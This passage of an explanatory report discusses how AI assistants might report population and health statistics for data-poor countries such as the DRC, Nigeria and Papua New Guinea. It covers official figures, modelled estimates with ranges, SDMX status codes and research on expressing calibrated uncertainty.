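Finding the right dataset is a large part of the difficulty. Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, tested four language models on 2,241 tables from Statistics Netherlands, about half of them in English and half in Dutch. The models had to write queries in SQL, a standard database language. One of the researchers' measures, observation F1, compares the measures and category codes in the model's query with those in the correct query. If *P* is the share of the model's selections that are correct and *R* is the share of the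 correct selections that the model found, then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and the score is zero if the model chose none of the right measures.

In one example question, the user wants the average number of pupils at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. The correct query has one measure (enrolled pupils) and five codes, for the type of school, its religion, its size and the two years. If a model gets everything right except the size, *P* and *R* are both 5/6 and F1 is 0.83, but the user receives a number for the wrong schools.

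The best model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 0.87 on English questions when the researchers supplied the right tables, and 0.62 when it had to work from search results. Much of the drop was due to the search tool, because its top five results were missing at least one needed table for 35 percent of the English questions.

Some apparent errors came from the scoring. On a stricter measure, which compared the query's output with an expected table, no model got more than 16 percent right. For example, GPT-6 correctly returned the electricity delivered to one sector in the town of Amstelveen, but lost the point because it left out columns repeating the town, year and sector. Necula's test had a similar problem. The instructions in its first version did not say how to label rankings and units, and the score with a metadata card and error messages was 53.3 percent, compared with 76.7 percent in the later version.

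Asking a second model would catch only some of the errors. Even when given the right tables, all four models chose wrong category codes on the same 45 of 307 English questions and 79 of 294 Dutch ones.

Both benchmarks used well-documented European data, and every question had an answer. Lageweg and colleagues left out questions that the data could not answer. They recommend adding such questions in future, since users would benefit from learning which data are unavailable, withdrawn or confidential, and why. Without that test, it is unclear how often a retrieval system would report that a statistic is missing rather than return the nearest series it could find.

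### Papua New Guinea and Nigeria

Papua New Guinea's official population was 9.4 million, but an unreleased estimate commissioned by the United Nations was about 17 million. If the higher number was right, vaccines for 9.4 million people would have covered 55 percent of the population, and income per head would have been 45 percent lower than the official statistics implied.

An assistant that followed the official-figure rule would have answered 9.4 million and named the government as its source. It would have had good reason to, because the competing UN-commissioned study was unreleased and outsiders could not check its methods. But a planner would have wanted to know that the study's estimate was 81 percent higher. The rule can allow for this if the assistant gives the official figure first and then mentions the dispute. An assistant that averaged the two would have said 13.2 million,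 a number neither side had proposed.

Papua New Guinea held a census in 2024. This supports retrieval because an assistant that checks the statistical office's figures can use a new count as soon as the office publishes it, while a model answering from memory may keep repeating the old dispute.

Nigeria's problem is that parliamentary seats and shares of oil revenue both depend on the population count. Its last census was in 2006. To see the incentive, imagine a country of 200 million people that divides a fund among its states strictly by population. A state with 10 million people is entitled to 5 percent.

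| What the states report | This state's share | National total |
|---|---|---|
| Every state reports the truth | 5.0% | 200 million |
| Only this state adds 20% | 5.9% | 202 million |
| Every other state adds 20% | 4.2% | 238 million |
| Every state adds 20% | 5.0% | 240 million |

Each state does better by exaggerating, whatever the others do. If they all exaggerate equally, the money is still divided correctly, but the national total is 20 percent too high. An official figure can therefore be good enough for sharing out money and still be a poor estimate of how many people live in a country. Real revenue formulas include other factors, and this example is not evidence that Nigeria's count was inflated.

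Nigeria's current population figures are also projections from the 2006 census, which is now 20 years old, so they could be far off even if that census had been perfect.

The Nigerian case can also be used to defend quoting official figures. Because so much money and power depend on the count, an assistant that offered its own lower number for a particular state would be taking sides, with no mandate and possibly no better data. That is a strong reason to attribute the number to the agency that published it, but it does not make the number more likely to be right. An assistant that says "Nigeria has" instead of "the government estimates" is endorsing the figure.

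### When a projection looks like a count

The main objection to this approach is that a database gives projections as exactly as counts, as FRED does with its yearly Congolese totals. A system can copy FRED's 2020 value correctly even if the value is inaccurate, and both the exact digits and the citation make it look more reliable.

The best reply is that the database can also carry a label saying what kind of number it is. Many international organisations exchange data using a standard called SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), which provides a code for the status of each observation. The code list published by SDMX includes these:

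| Code | Meaning | How it could apply to a population figure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal value | A census total with no special qualification |
| E | Estimated value | The national office calculated a 2020 total without a recent count |
| I | Value imputed by a receiving agency | An international body filled a gap in the data that a country sent |
| F | Forecast value | A projected total for 2030 |

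In SDMX, a number is a forecast (F) if it concerns the future and an estimate (E) if it concerns something that already exists, whatever method produced it. A 2020 population projected from a 1984 census is therefore an estimate, even though demographers would call it a projection.

An assistant could use these codes to choose its wording, such as "the census counted" for a census total with code A, "the national office estimates" for E, and "the UN filled this gap with an estimate" for I. A developer could make this a fixed rule, so the wording would not depend on the model's judgement of how reliable the number was. The standard's definition of observation status also covers missing values, so a database can record that a figure does not exist. Such a code could mark the missing US unemployment rate for October 2025.

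However, according to SDMX's *Version 2.3 of CL_OBS_STATUS Released*, users can assume code A, "normal", when an observation has no code. An estimate can therefore be mistaken for a normal value if an office forgets to label it or a website drops the label when copying the data. A cautious assistant should treat a missing code as unknown and look for the method in the accompanying documents.

Code E also covers estimates of very different reliability. An office may use it for a figure it calculated two years after a good census or 36 years after a doubtful one, when an error in the growth rate has had far longer to compound. SDMX lets agencies explain an estimate in a free-text comment, and the year of the last census would be the most useful detail to include. An assistant would then have to request the comment along with the number and show both to the user.

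Even with labels, the assistant has to choose which official figure to quote. For the DRC in 2020, the government, the UN and the U.S. Census Bureau all have different totals. If the assistant uses the original national source, as Verhulst and Zable would generally prefer, it gets a number produced by an unclear method. The UN documents its methods better, but it produces its numbers outside the country and from much the same old data. A workable rule is to quote the national office's figure when the office has one for that year and explains it, and otherwise to quote the UN's and say so.

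### The official-figure answer for the Democratic Republic of the Congo

A user who asks how many people live in the country today wants a current number. The government's 2020 figure is out of date, so this rule points to the UN projection that Worldometer displays to the last person. The assistant should round it, because the last few digits come from the arithmetic of the projection, and should state the year of the only census. It would reply:

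> The United Nations puts the population at about 116.5 million in mid-2026. This is a projection because the country's only census was in 1984. The most recent government figure I have is 94.9 million for 2020, close to the UN's 96.0 million for that year. The government plans a new census for July 2027. I would cite the 116.5 million as a UN projection for 2026.

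## The case for giving an estimate with a range

An assistant could give its best estimate and a range. A user who is told only that the UN puts the Congolese population at 116.5 million knows where the number came from, but not how far off it could be. Ministries, charities and companies will decide how many vaccines to buy or clinics to build even if nobody has counted the population. Without a figure, each will make a private guess that nobody else can check. Other people can criticise the assumptions behind a stated estimate, and the range is a reminder not to rely too heavily on the central figure.

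The fullest defense of giving an estimate with a range comes from researchers who produce global health statistics. They were arguing about what institutes and UN agencies should publish, not about AI assistants.

### Why health researchers estimate every country

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much death and illness each disease, injury and health risk causes in every country, for every year since 1990. The World Bank commissioned the first version in the early 1990s. The University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), funded largely by the Gates Foundation, now produces it. The 2017 edition covered 354 diseases and injuries (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2020, *Metric partnerships*).

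IHME's *Protocol for the Global Burden of Diseases, Injuries, and Risk Factors Study* (2018) treats an uncertain estimate as better than none, even when there are no data, because people often take a missing estimate to mean that a condition does no harm. IHME also requires the deaths from each cause to add up to total deaths. Suppose 1,000 people die in a district and malaria kills 150 of them, but researchers leave malaria blank. Either the listed causes account for only 850 deaths, or the researchers have attributed the 150 malaria deaths to other causes.

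From 1957 to 1998, the statistical yearbook of the World Health Organization (WHO) printed the figures that countries reported, with uncertain ones in italics and blanks where WHO had no acceptable data (AbouZahr, Boerma and Hogan, 2017, *Global estimates of country health indicators*). WHO's 2016 report had few blanks, although many countries still had no data. *Improving reporting of health estimates* (Stevens, Hogan and Boerma, 2016) notes that for more than half of the 35 health indicators considered, fewer than 75 percent of countries had data, and for four indicators, fewer than 40 percent did.

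AbouZahr and colleagues give several reasons for the change. Donors want current figures that they can compare across countries, and a model costs far less than years of work on a country's statistical system. Outside estimates are also partly protected from political pressure. Failing to reduce maternal deaths can end a health minister's career, which may lead the minister to prefer a flattering figure. An assistant that quotes only the official figure would repeat it.

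### Maternal deaths in countries without data

The maternal mortality ratio is the number of women who die from pregnancy-related causes, while pregnant or within 42 days of the end of the pregnancy, per 100,000 live births. *Trends in maternal mortality estimates 2000 to 2023* (2025), a report by WHO and four other international bodies, gives a ratio for 195 countries and territories.

Data on maternal deaths are scarce where most of the deaths occur. Sub-Saharan Africa had about 70 percent of the world's maternal deaths in 2023 but supplied only 19 percent of the data, measured in country-years. Household surveys, including the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), provided 915 of the region's 1,063 country-years. The US government ended its DHS contract in 2025, so later editions may have little new African data, but the model can still produce a figure for every country.

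*A Bayesian approach to the global estimation of maternal mortality* (Alkema, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the original version of the model. In the database the model used, 20 of 183 countries, including Papua New Guinea, had no data, and another 22 had a single observation.

The current version works roughly like this:

1. The model predicts what share of deaths among women aged 15 to 49 are maternal, using income per head, the fertility rate and the proportion of births that a skilled health worker attends.
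2. It adjusts the prediction for the country's region. If the country has data, it also adjusts for the country itself.
3. If the country's data show maternal mortality falling faster or slower than predicted, the estimate follows the data. Without data, the trend depends entirely on income, fertility and birth attendance.
4. It multiplies the share by the UN's estimate of all deaths among women of that age, and divides by the UN's estimate of births.

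(WHO models HIV-related deaths and the COVID-19 years separately.) The last step is

ratio = 100,000 × *s* × *D* / *B*,

where *s* is the maternal share, *D* is deaths among women aged 15 to 49 and *B* is live births. If the UN has overestimated the DRC's population by 10 percent at every age, *D* and *B* are both 10 percent too high and the error cancels. It does not cancel in the number of maternal deaths, which WHO puts at 19,000 for 2023. A user asking about maternal deaths in the DRC should therefore get the ratio as well as the number.

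WHO's ranges show how much the quality of the evidence varies. These are five of the nine countries with the highest ratios in 2023:

| Country | Estimate | 80% range | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 993 | 718 to 1,540 | 2.1 |
| Central African Republic | 692 | 333 to 1,299 | 3.9 |
| South Sudan | 692 | 400 to 1,254 | 3.1 |
| Somalia | 563 | 244 to 1,089 | 4.5 |
| Benin | 518 | 393 to 740 | 1.9 |

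An assistant that ranked Somalia and Benin would be claiming to know more than WHO does. Somalia's estimate is slightly worse, but its range extends well beyond Benin's at both ends.

WHO gives 80 percent ranges for maternal mortality, rather than the more usual 95, because the estimates are so uncertain. IHME uses 95 percent ranges. An assistant that quotes both without giving the percentages will make WHO's estimates look more certain than they are.

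Rich countries' maternal mortality figures need some modelling too. Alkema and colleagues cite an investigation that found Japan's death register had under-reported maternal deaths by 35 percent in 2005. A rule against modelled estimates would therefore also exclude figures for many countries that have data.

### How an estimate borrows strength

Statisticians can estimate a value for a place with little or no data by using data from similar places, a method they call **borrowing strength**. *Estimating causes of maternal death in data-sparse contexts* (2021) explains that the usual tool is a hierarchical model, which groups countries so that data from well-documented populations can inform the estimates for those without data.

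Here is an invented example, much simpler than the UN's model. A country has no data on maternal deaths. Its neighbours' ratios centre on 400 deaths per 100,000 births, with a spread (standard deviation) of 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a ratio of 800 is as far from the centre as a ratio of 200, which suits a quantity that cannot fall below zero. If we assume that the country resembles its neighbours, its 95 percent range is

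400 × e^(±1.96 × 0.4), or about 183 to 876.

A local survey then finds a ratio of 600, with a log-scale error of 0.2. To combine the two, we weight each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its spread:

| Source | Centre | Log-scale spread | Precision | Weight | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring countries | 400 | 0.4 | 6.25 | 20% | 183 to 876 |
| Local survey | 600 | 0.2 | 25 | 80% | 405 to 888 |
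| Combined | 553 | 0.18 | 31.25 | | 390 to 785 |

The survey's error is half the regional spread, so the survey gets four times the weight. The combined estimate is 400^0.2 × 600^0.8, or about 553. Its spread is 1/√31.25, or about 0.18, which gives a range of about 390 to 785. A less accurate survey, with an error of 0.4, would get the same weight as the region and move the estimate only to about 490.

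Even the first, wide range can settle some questions. The UN's goal is a global ratio below 70 by 2030, and a country with a ratio between 183 and 876 is clearly above that. Other decisions need the survey. Suppose a donor pays for emergency care wherever the ratio is over 500. The chance that this country qualifies is about 29 percent before the survey and 71 percent after it.

The range also depends on how similar we assume the countries are. If the regional spread were 0.6, the range would be 123 to 1,297 without a survey. The survey would narrow it to 397 to 836, close to the earlier result. The assumption matters most where there is no local data, and there nobody can check it. A war that stops interviewers from working may also raise maternal mortality, in which case the neighbours' average is too low and the true value may lie above the whole range.

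Borrowing can also go wrong when a country is known to differ from its neighbours. *The global burden of disease study 2013* notes that IHME's study reported two rabies deaths in Australia, which experts consider free of the disease. IHME's study also reported five in the UK for 2013 alone, although only four had been recorded there since 2000, all in people bitten abroad. The paper suggests forcing such estimates to zero. It also describes a sensible rule from work on parasitic infections: use national data where suitable, predict from similar countries where there are only scattered case reports, and predict no cases where there are neither data nor reports and the disease is not known to occur.

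Some estimates of how common a disease is in a country use no data from that country. *Global Skin Disease Morbidity and Mortality* reports that for most skin diseases, IHME based its predictions for countries without data solely on data from other countries in the same region or a wider group of regions. An assistant asked how common eczema is in such a country could quote the prediction, but it should call it a regional figure.

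### What an estimate should disclose

In 2016 an expert group convened by WHO published the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), which list 18 things a study must report. The third column of the table below shows which of these an assistant could fit into a few sentences.

| Item | What the study must report | In a short answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What it estimates, for whom and for when | Yes |
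| 2 | Who paid for the work | By link |
| 3 | How the researchers found and obtained the data | By link |
| 4 | Which data they included and excluded, and why | By link |
| 5 | The main characteristics of every data source | The latest local source and its year |
| 6 | Which data may be badly biased | The most serious problem |
| 7 | Any other data the analysis used | By link |
| 8 | The input data, in a usable file | By link |
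| 9 | An overview of the method | Yes, in a sentence |
| 10 | Every step of the analysis, with formulas | By link |
| 11 | How the researchers chose the final model | By link |
| 12 | How well the model performed, if they tested it | Yes, in a sentence |
| 13 | How they calculated the uncertainty, and what they left out | The main omission |
| 14 | Where to get the computer code | By link |
| 15 | The estimates, in a usable file | By link |
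| 16 | A range or other measure of uncertainty | Yes |
| 17 | How the results fit other evidence, and why they differ from earlier ones | Any large disagreement |
| 18 | The limitations | The main one |

A good short answer might be "about 563 deaths per 100,000 births in Somalia in 2023, with an 80 percent range of 244 to 1,089, according to a WHO model". If there is room for one more fact, the year of the latest local data is probably the most useful, because the user can use it to judge how much of the estimate is prediction.

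An assistant can link to a data file or code only if its estimate comes from a published study. If it makes its own estimate during a conversation, it can still show its arithmetic, as long as it actually calculated the number that way. Where a published estimate exists, the guidelines favour quoting it.

Disclosure does not make an estimate accurate. *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage* notes that a study can comply with GATHER, giving readers the information they need to judge it, and still be poor. IHME says its study has complied fully since the 2015 edition, but AbouZahr and colleagues report that even skilled technicians with good resources find the study's adjustments to the data hard to replicate.

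A range covers only the errors that the researchers thought to include. IHME estimated that malaria killed 1.24 million people in 2010, while WHO's figure was 655,000. Among people aged five and over, IHME's estimate was more than five times WHO's. Tichenor and Sridhar trace part of the gap to interviews with bereaved families. The two organisations interpreted adult deaths from unexplained fever differently, and neither organisation's range necessarily allows for the other's interpretation. When two serious organisations disagree this much, an assistant should give both figures.

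### Whether estimates weaken the demand for data

Critics accept that some modelling is necessary but worry that a full table of numbers can make a country's statistics look finished. Boerma and Mathers (2015), in *The World Health Organization and global health estimates*, concede that filling gaps with sophisticated models can reduce the pressure on governments and development agencies to improve their information systems. The concession is more credible because both men were WHO statisticians whose own department produced such estimates. They also wrote that more than 100 countries lacked reliable data on deaths by age, sex and cause.

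A World Bank team had a similar worry in 2018, when it was preparing the Human Capital Index, which compares how much countries invest in their people's health and education. The team considered using IHME's estimates but decided against it because too many relied on scarce data. Tichenor and Sridhar describe a public talk that year in which a team member said that ministers would not recognise the numbers, and that Bank staff would lose their platform for urging governments to collect better data. Changes from year to year might also come from new methods rather than new conditions.

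WHO recalculates the whole series since 2000 in every edition and warns readers not to treat differences between editions as trends. An assistant comparing a country's 2015 and 2023 ratios should therefore take both from the same edition, because taking the 2015 ratio from an old report and the 2023 ratio from the new one could lead it to report progress that never happened.

Estimates for countries with no data also cannot show whether a policy worked. Suppose a government builds blood banks and halves the number of women who bleed to death in childbirth. If income, fertility and the share of births with a skilled attendant stay the same, WHO's modelled estimate will not reflect the improvement until someone collects data. AbouZahr and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to judge such a country's progress by global estimates.

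*Bridging the data gaps* (AbouZahr, Boerma and Byass, 2017) observes that the long series of health figures people see in charts come mostly from agencies and academics based in high-income countries. National statisticians complain that their office may send in survey results and get back a figure so heavily adjusted that its own staff cannot explain it to their minister. The people closest to the problem may not believe the figure. In Malawi, an anthropologist met hospital workers who were shocked at how low the official maternal mortality estimates were, given how often they still saw women die.

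Modellers reply that they never meant estimates to replace data. IHME and WHO wrote in a 2018 agreement that "estimates are no replacement for data from strong surveillance systems". Modellers also have evidence that estimating can bring in data. When WHO consulted governments on its draft maternal mortality figures in late 2024, it received additional data for the model. Boerma and Mathers add that when two organisations publish very different estimates for the same country, the disagreement draws attention to the missing data.

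AbouZahr and colleagues report that global estimates prompted Brazil, Chile, Mexico, South Africa and Thailand to produce their own, using national data and assumptions. For HIV, regional workshops and easy-to-use software helped most countries learn to make their own estimates, which led to better data. But that effort took many years and many millions of dollars, at a time when donors gave HIV exceptional priority. Work on child and maternal deaths has received much less funding.

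None of this shows what would have happened without the estimates. WHO printed blanks for decades and death registration still did not become complete, so visible gaps are not enough to bring that about. But the Demographic and Health Surveys began during those years, partly because the figures that countries reported were so poor. The evidence on both sides consists mostly of examples and professional judgement, and much of it comes from a small group of people. Boerma, for instance, co-wrote four of the papers that this debate draws on.

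An assistant can avoid part of the problem by beginning its answer with "nobody has measured this", but a government could still decide that an estimate is good enough and put off the next survey.

### A range for the Congolese population

An assistant can use the UN projection of 116.5 million for 2026 as its central estimate of the DRC's population. If it cannot find a published range, it can calculate a rough one from the two main sources of error, the 1984 census and the growth rate since then.

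Suppose we are 95 percent confident that the census was within about 10 percent of the truth, and that the average growth rate since then is within half a percentage point of the one behind the UN figure. Half a point is a judgement, but a reasonable one, because a full point was enough to produce the whole spread of published estimates for 2020. Over 42 years, an error of half a point a year adds up to 42 × 0.005, or 0.21 on the log scale. The census error is about 0.10. If the two errors are independent, they combine to

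√(0.21² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.23,

so the true population could be higher or lower by a factor of e^0.23, or about 1.26. That gives a range of about 92 to 147 million, which the assistant should round to 90 to 150 million.

At 3 percent annual growth, the lowest published estimate for 2020, 73 million, would reach about 87 million in 2026, just below the range. Anyone who takes that estimate seriously would need a wider range, and only a new count can show which estimate is right.

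An assistant following this approach would reply:

> The population is probably about 115 million in 2026, but it could be anywhere from 90 to 150 million. Nobody has counted it since 1984. The central figure is a rounded UN projection. I roughly calculated the range myself, allowing for errors in the 1984 census and in the growth rate since then, and I would give it about a 95 percent chance of containing the true number. If you are using this estimate to plan something, it would help to check whether your plan still works at both ends of the range. A census planned for July 2027 should narrow the range considerably.

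## The case for saying how sure the model is

An assistant could also give the figure it has and match the wording to its confidence, stating the figure flatly when it is sure and adding "I think" when it is not. Most of the arguments for the other three answers began with statistical agencies, while this one was about language models from the start. However, it was developed to address a different problem, mistakes about facts that somebody has already recorded.

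### Treating only confident errors as hallucinations

AI researchers often call any false statement from a model a hallucination. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose limiting the term to errors that a model states without suitable qualification. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if it simply states that Botswana's 2022 census counted 2.44 million people, when the count was 2.36 million. If it instead says "I think it was about 2.44 million, but I'm not sure", it has guessed wrong, but the user knows to check.

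Yona and colleagues argue that models cannot fully separate their right answers from their wrong ones, so a model that abstains whenever it might be wrong also withholds many right answers. If a well-calibrated model has 60 percent confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining on all of them avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 correct answers. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, with its threshold at 0.75, would favour abstaining on all 100. Yona and colleagues would have the model give all 100 and mark each one as uncertain.

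The wording has to vary from answer to answer, because adding "I may be wrong" to every answer doesn't help readers decide what to check. The researchers call their goal **faithful uncertainty**, meaning that the confidence a reader infers from the words matches the model's internal confidence in that answer. They think this is more achievable than eliminating errors, because a model would need to detect only its own confidence, which depends on its weights, rather than whether the answer is true.

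### Measuring confidence by asking again

One way to measure internal confidence is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the contradictions. If a model gives an answer *A* and then *k* more answers to the same question,

confidence in *A* = 1 − (number of answers that contradict *A*) / *k*.

Suppose a model says that Botswana's 2022 census counted 2.36 million people, and we ask it ten more times. Six answers match the first and four say 2.44 million, so the confidence is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6.

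The next step is to measure how certain the wording sounds, as the probability that a reader would give the claim after seeing only the question and the response. In practice, a second language model plays the reader. For a response with one claim, faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between the two numbers:

| Wording | Probability the reader infers | Gap from 0.6 | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The census counted 2.36 million people." | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
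| "I think the census counted about 2.36 million." | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "I really don't know. Possibly 2.36 million?" | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The measure penalizes hedging too much as heavily as hedging too little. A model that is sure of most of its answers could still score well by always sounding certain, so Yona and colleagues also use a version that gives each level of confidence equal weight. On that version, a model scores 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its confidence. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their wording is only weakly related to their confidence.

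Someone also has to decide when two numbers contradict each other. "2.36 million" and "2,358,613" surely agree. A vaguer claim is harder to contradict, so "between 2 and 3 million" would get a confidence of 1 in this example. An assistant could therefore combine this approach with a range. But repeated sampling measures only how much the model's answers vary, and the true value may be higher or lower than all of them.

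Training a model to do this is difficult because the right amount of hedging depends on what the model knows at the time, while developers usually teach hedging with a fixed set of example answers. An example that says "I don't know" about a fact the model has learned will teach it false doubt. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names something obscure. It might then hedge about the population of every small African country, including those with a recent census.

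### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version tells them to express uncertainty whenever it would, or should, change what the user does. The models should be more explicit the greater the uncertainty and the worse the consequences of an error.

OpenAI distinguishes, at least in outline, what the model doesn't know from what people in general don't know. Its list of causes of uncertainty has separate entries for limits on the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, and "inherent world limitations", where no definitive answer is possible. Its examples of the last are subjective experiences, private information and historical counterfactuals. A missing statistic, such as the population of the DRC, doesn't quite fit there, because the country has a definite number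 of inhabitants and a census could have counted them.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking is stricter about hedged errors than Yona and colleagues, who regard them as useful hypotheses. If a hedged right answer scores *a* points more than silence and a hedged wrong one scores *b* points less, hedging is better than silence only when the chance of being right is above *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is 50 percent when *a* and *b* are equal. The ranking has no separate entry for the answer "nobody has measured this", which should count as a confident right answer when it is true.

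The document's population example shows how hard these rules are to apply. A user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves a reply in which the assistant searches the web and gives a UN-based estimate from Worldometer, "approximately 6,972,807", for January 2025. It rejects a reply that says the population is currently 6,109,644 according to the 2022 census, because it considers this figure probably out of date.

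The approved figure is 14 percent above the census count. Growth is unlikely to explain the difference, since even over three full years the population would have had to grow 4.5 percent a year, and demographers assume roughly 3 percent for the DRC. The census may have missed people, so the UN-based figure could still be closer to the truth. But a user who sees only one of these numbers won't learn that they conflict. The approved reply also keeps all seven digits, although the same passage says models should round numbers they are unsure of. A better reply than either would have been: "The 2022 census counted 6.1 million people, but UN-based estimates for 2025 are about 7.0 million."

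Two other OpenAI instructions apply when statistics are missing. By default, a model should express uncertainty in conversational language and give percentages or confidence intervals only if someone asks for them. Plain ranges are allowed, so it can put the DRC's population "between 90 and 150 million", but adding "with 95 percent probability" goes against the default. And when a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI wants the model to give the reported reasons and say that neither company has confirmed them, and rejects a reply that it's all speculation. By analogy, an assistant should give the published Congolese estimates and say that no recent count supports them.

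OpenAI has since revised the document in an August update, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The first change could help with missing statistics, because someone who asks for the October 2025 US unemployment rate assumes there is one.

The honesty section of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude, the company's language model, to have calibrated uncertainty "based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. It also asks Claude to acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and not to convey more or less confidence than it has. The section does not distinguish between what the model doesn't know and what nobody knows.

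Anthropic's standard suits missing statistics better than repeated sampling does because it requires confidence to depend on evidence. A model that has learned one Congolese projection perfectly still has little evidence about the population. Anthropic also counts technically true statements and selective emphasis as deceptive if they create a false impression. Giving the UN projection to the last digit without mentioning the 1984 census could do that. Claude can't avoid the problem by being vague, since Anthropic treats deliberately noncommittal answers as a breach of honesty if they are meant to avoid controversy.

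Models do not always follow their instructions. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models on 596 short prompts covering 225 parts of the Model Spec, with another model as the grader. Overall compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test averaged fewer than three prompts per part, so it is weak evidence of how well the models follow any single rule, including the one on uncertainty.

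### When every answer repeats the same projection

Suppose a model was trained on hundreds of websites that give the UN's 2026 projection for the DRC's population, 116.5 million. We ask it for the population, then ask ten more times, and get the same answer every time. The model's confidence is 1, so the most faithful wording states without hedging that the population is 116.5 million.

Here the model states with certainty a number that nobody has counted, but in the Botswana example it hedges about a figure from the March 2022 census.

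A model asked ten times for the population of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2020 might give the UN's total five times, the government's three times and the U.S. Census Bureau's twice. Its confidence in the UN total would be 0.5, so it would hedge. Hedging is better than presenting one total as certain, but the model's confidence reflects how often each total appears in its training text. If websites stopped repeating the Census Bureau's figure, a newly trained model would be more confident, even though no one had learned anything new about the country's population.

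Web search may not help. Yona and colleagues want a model to search when it is unsure and answer directly when it is sure. This works well for a statistic the model hasn't learned, such as Botswana's census total. But a model that is certain of the Congolese figure has no reason to search, and may never find out how old the census is. If it does search, it may find the same projection on Worldometer and take that as confirmation.

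None of this refutes the proposal, which covers only short factual questions with clear ground truth and sets aside contested claims. But users do not say which kind of question they are asking. A developer who trains a model to answer without hedging whenever its answers agree with one another should expect it to do the same when asked for statistics that do not exist, unless the training also covers such questions.

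The paper calls errors that a model makes with real confidence "honest mistakes", and says that only more knowledge can fix them. Training can teach a model the settled fact that the DRC's only census was in 1984, but not how many people live there.

### Separating recall from evidence

An assistant could report both how sure it is that it remembers the published figure and how well founded that figure is. Yona and colleagues move toward this by arguing that a single confidence score is not enough. A model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks the knowledge, and they want different wording for each case, such as "It depends on what you meant" or "I do not recall". It would be natural to add "Nobody has measured this" for questions where no statistics exist.

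| | A recent census supports the figure | The figure is a projection from old data |
|---|---|---|
| **Sure of the figure** | "Botswana's 2022 census counted 2,358,613 people." | "The UN projects 116.5 million for the DRC, but the only census was in 1984." |
| **Unsure of the figure** | "I think Botswana's 2022 census counted about 2.4 million. The statistical office will have the exact total." | "I don't remember the UN's projection for the DRC exactly, and it is uncertain anyway." |

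Combining the model's confidence in its recall and the accuracy of the source into one score would hide what the user should do next. Suppose a model is 95 percent sure that it has recalled the UN's projection for the DRC correctly. Under the rough error margins used earlier to calculate a range of 90 to 150 million, that projection has about a 33 percent chance of being within 5 percent of the truth. For Botswana, suppose the model is 33 percent sure of its recall, but the census figure has a 95 percent chance of being that accurate. If we treat recall and accuracy as independent, the combined score is about 31 percent for both countries. Looking up the figure would raise Botswana's score to about 95 percent but the DRC's only to about 33 percent, and raising the DRC's further would require a new census.

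Repeated sampling can still help with part of the second judgement. "When was the DRC's last census?" and "Is this figure a count or a projection?" both have clear answers, so the original proposal covers them. An assistant could answer these questions before choosing its words. Developers could also write the training examples more easily, because whether a country has had a recent census doesn't depend on what a particular model has learned. They would only have to update the examples when a new count came out.

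The method would fail where the training text is wrong about a figure's source. A model that had read enough pages like Prostobank's could repeat the false census attribution ten times out of ten. An assistant should therefore check the source with the agency that produced the figure whenever it can.

### Likelihood and confidence in climate and intelligence reports

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already separate how probable something is from how good the evidence is. In 2010, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave its authors guidance on how to do this. They rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. When they can estimate the probability of an outcome, they use a separate set of likelihood terms.

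US intelligence agencies make a similar distinction in Intelligence Community Directive 203. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. The two systems define some of the same words differently:

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
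| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

Readers of these reports can look up what "likely" means, but someone using a chatbot usually can't. This is a reason to give a plain range for a population instead of relying on adjectives, as OpenAI's default allows.

Neither system has a scale for how well writers remember their sources, because they are expected to have those sources in front of them. An assistant that has just read the UN's table is in the same position, and can concentrate on the likely range and the quality of the evidence. How well it remembers a figure matters most when it answers from memory.

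The IPCC's attention to agreement needs care in the Congolese case, because the published totals are far from independent of one another.

### The answer for the Congo, with confidence stated

Applied strictly, faithful uncertainty could produce a one-line reply to the question of how many people live in the DRC: "About 116.5 million." The version that separates recall from evidence would be:

> I'm confident that the United Nations projects about 116.5 million people for mid-2026. I'm much less confident that this is close to the real population, because the country's only census was in 1984 and the projection depends on uncertain estimates of births, deaths and migration since then. Many websites give the same number, but they are mostly repeating the UN, so checking more of them won't help confirm it. The census planned for July 2027 should give a much better estimate.

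## How often models give wrong figures for data-poor countries

The sample replies about the Congolese population all assume that the assistant has the published figures right, but a model that answers from memory often gets them wrong. It gets most African statistics wrong even when a survey has measured them, so its errors mainly involve figures that exist but that the model hasn't learned. Researchers know much less about what models do when no statistic exists.

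### A hundred questions about Nigeria

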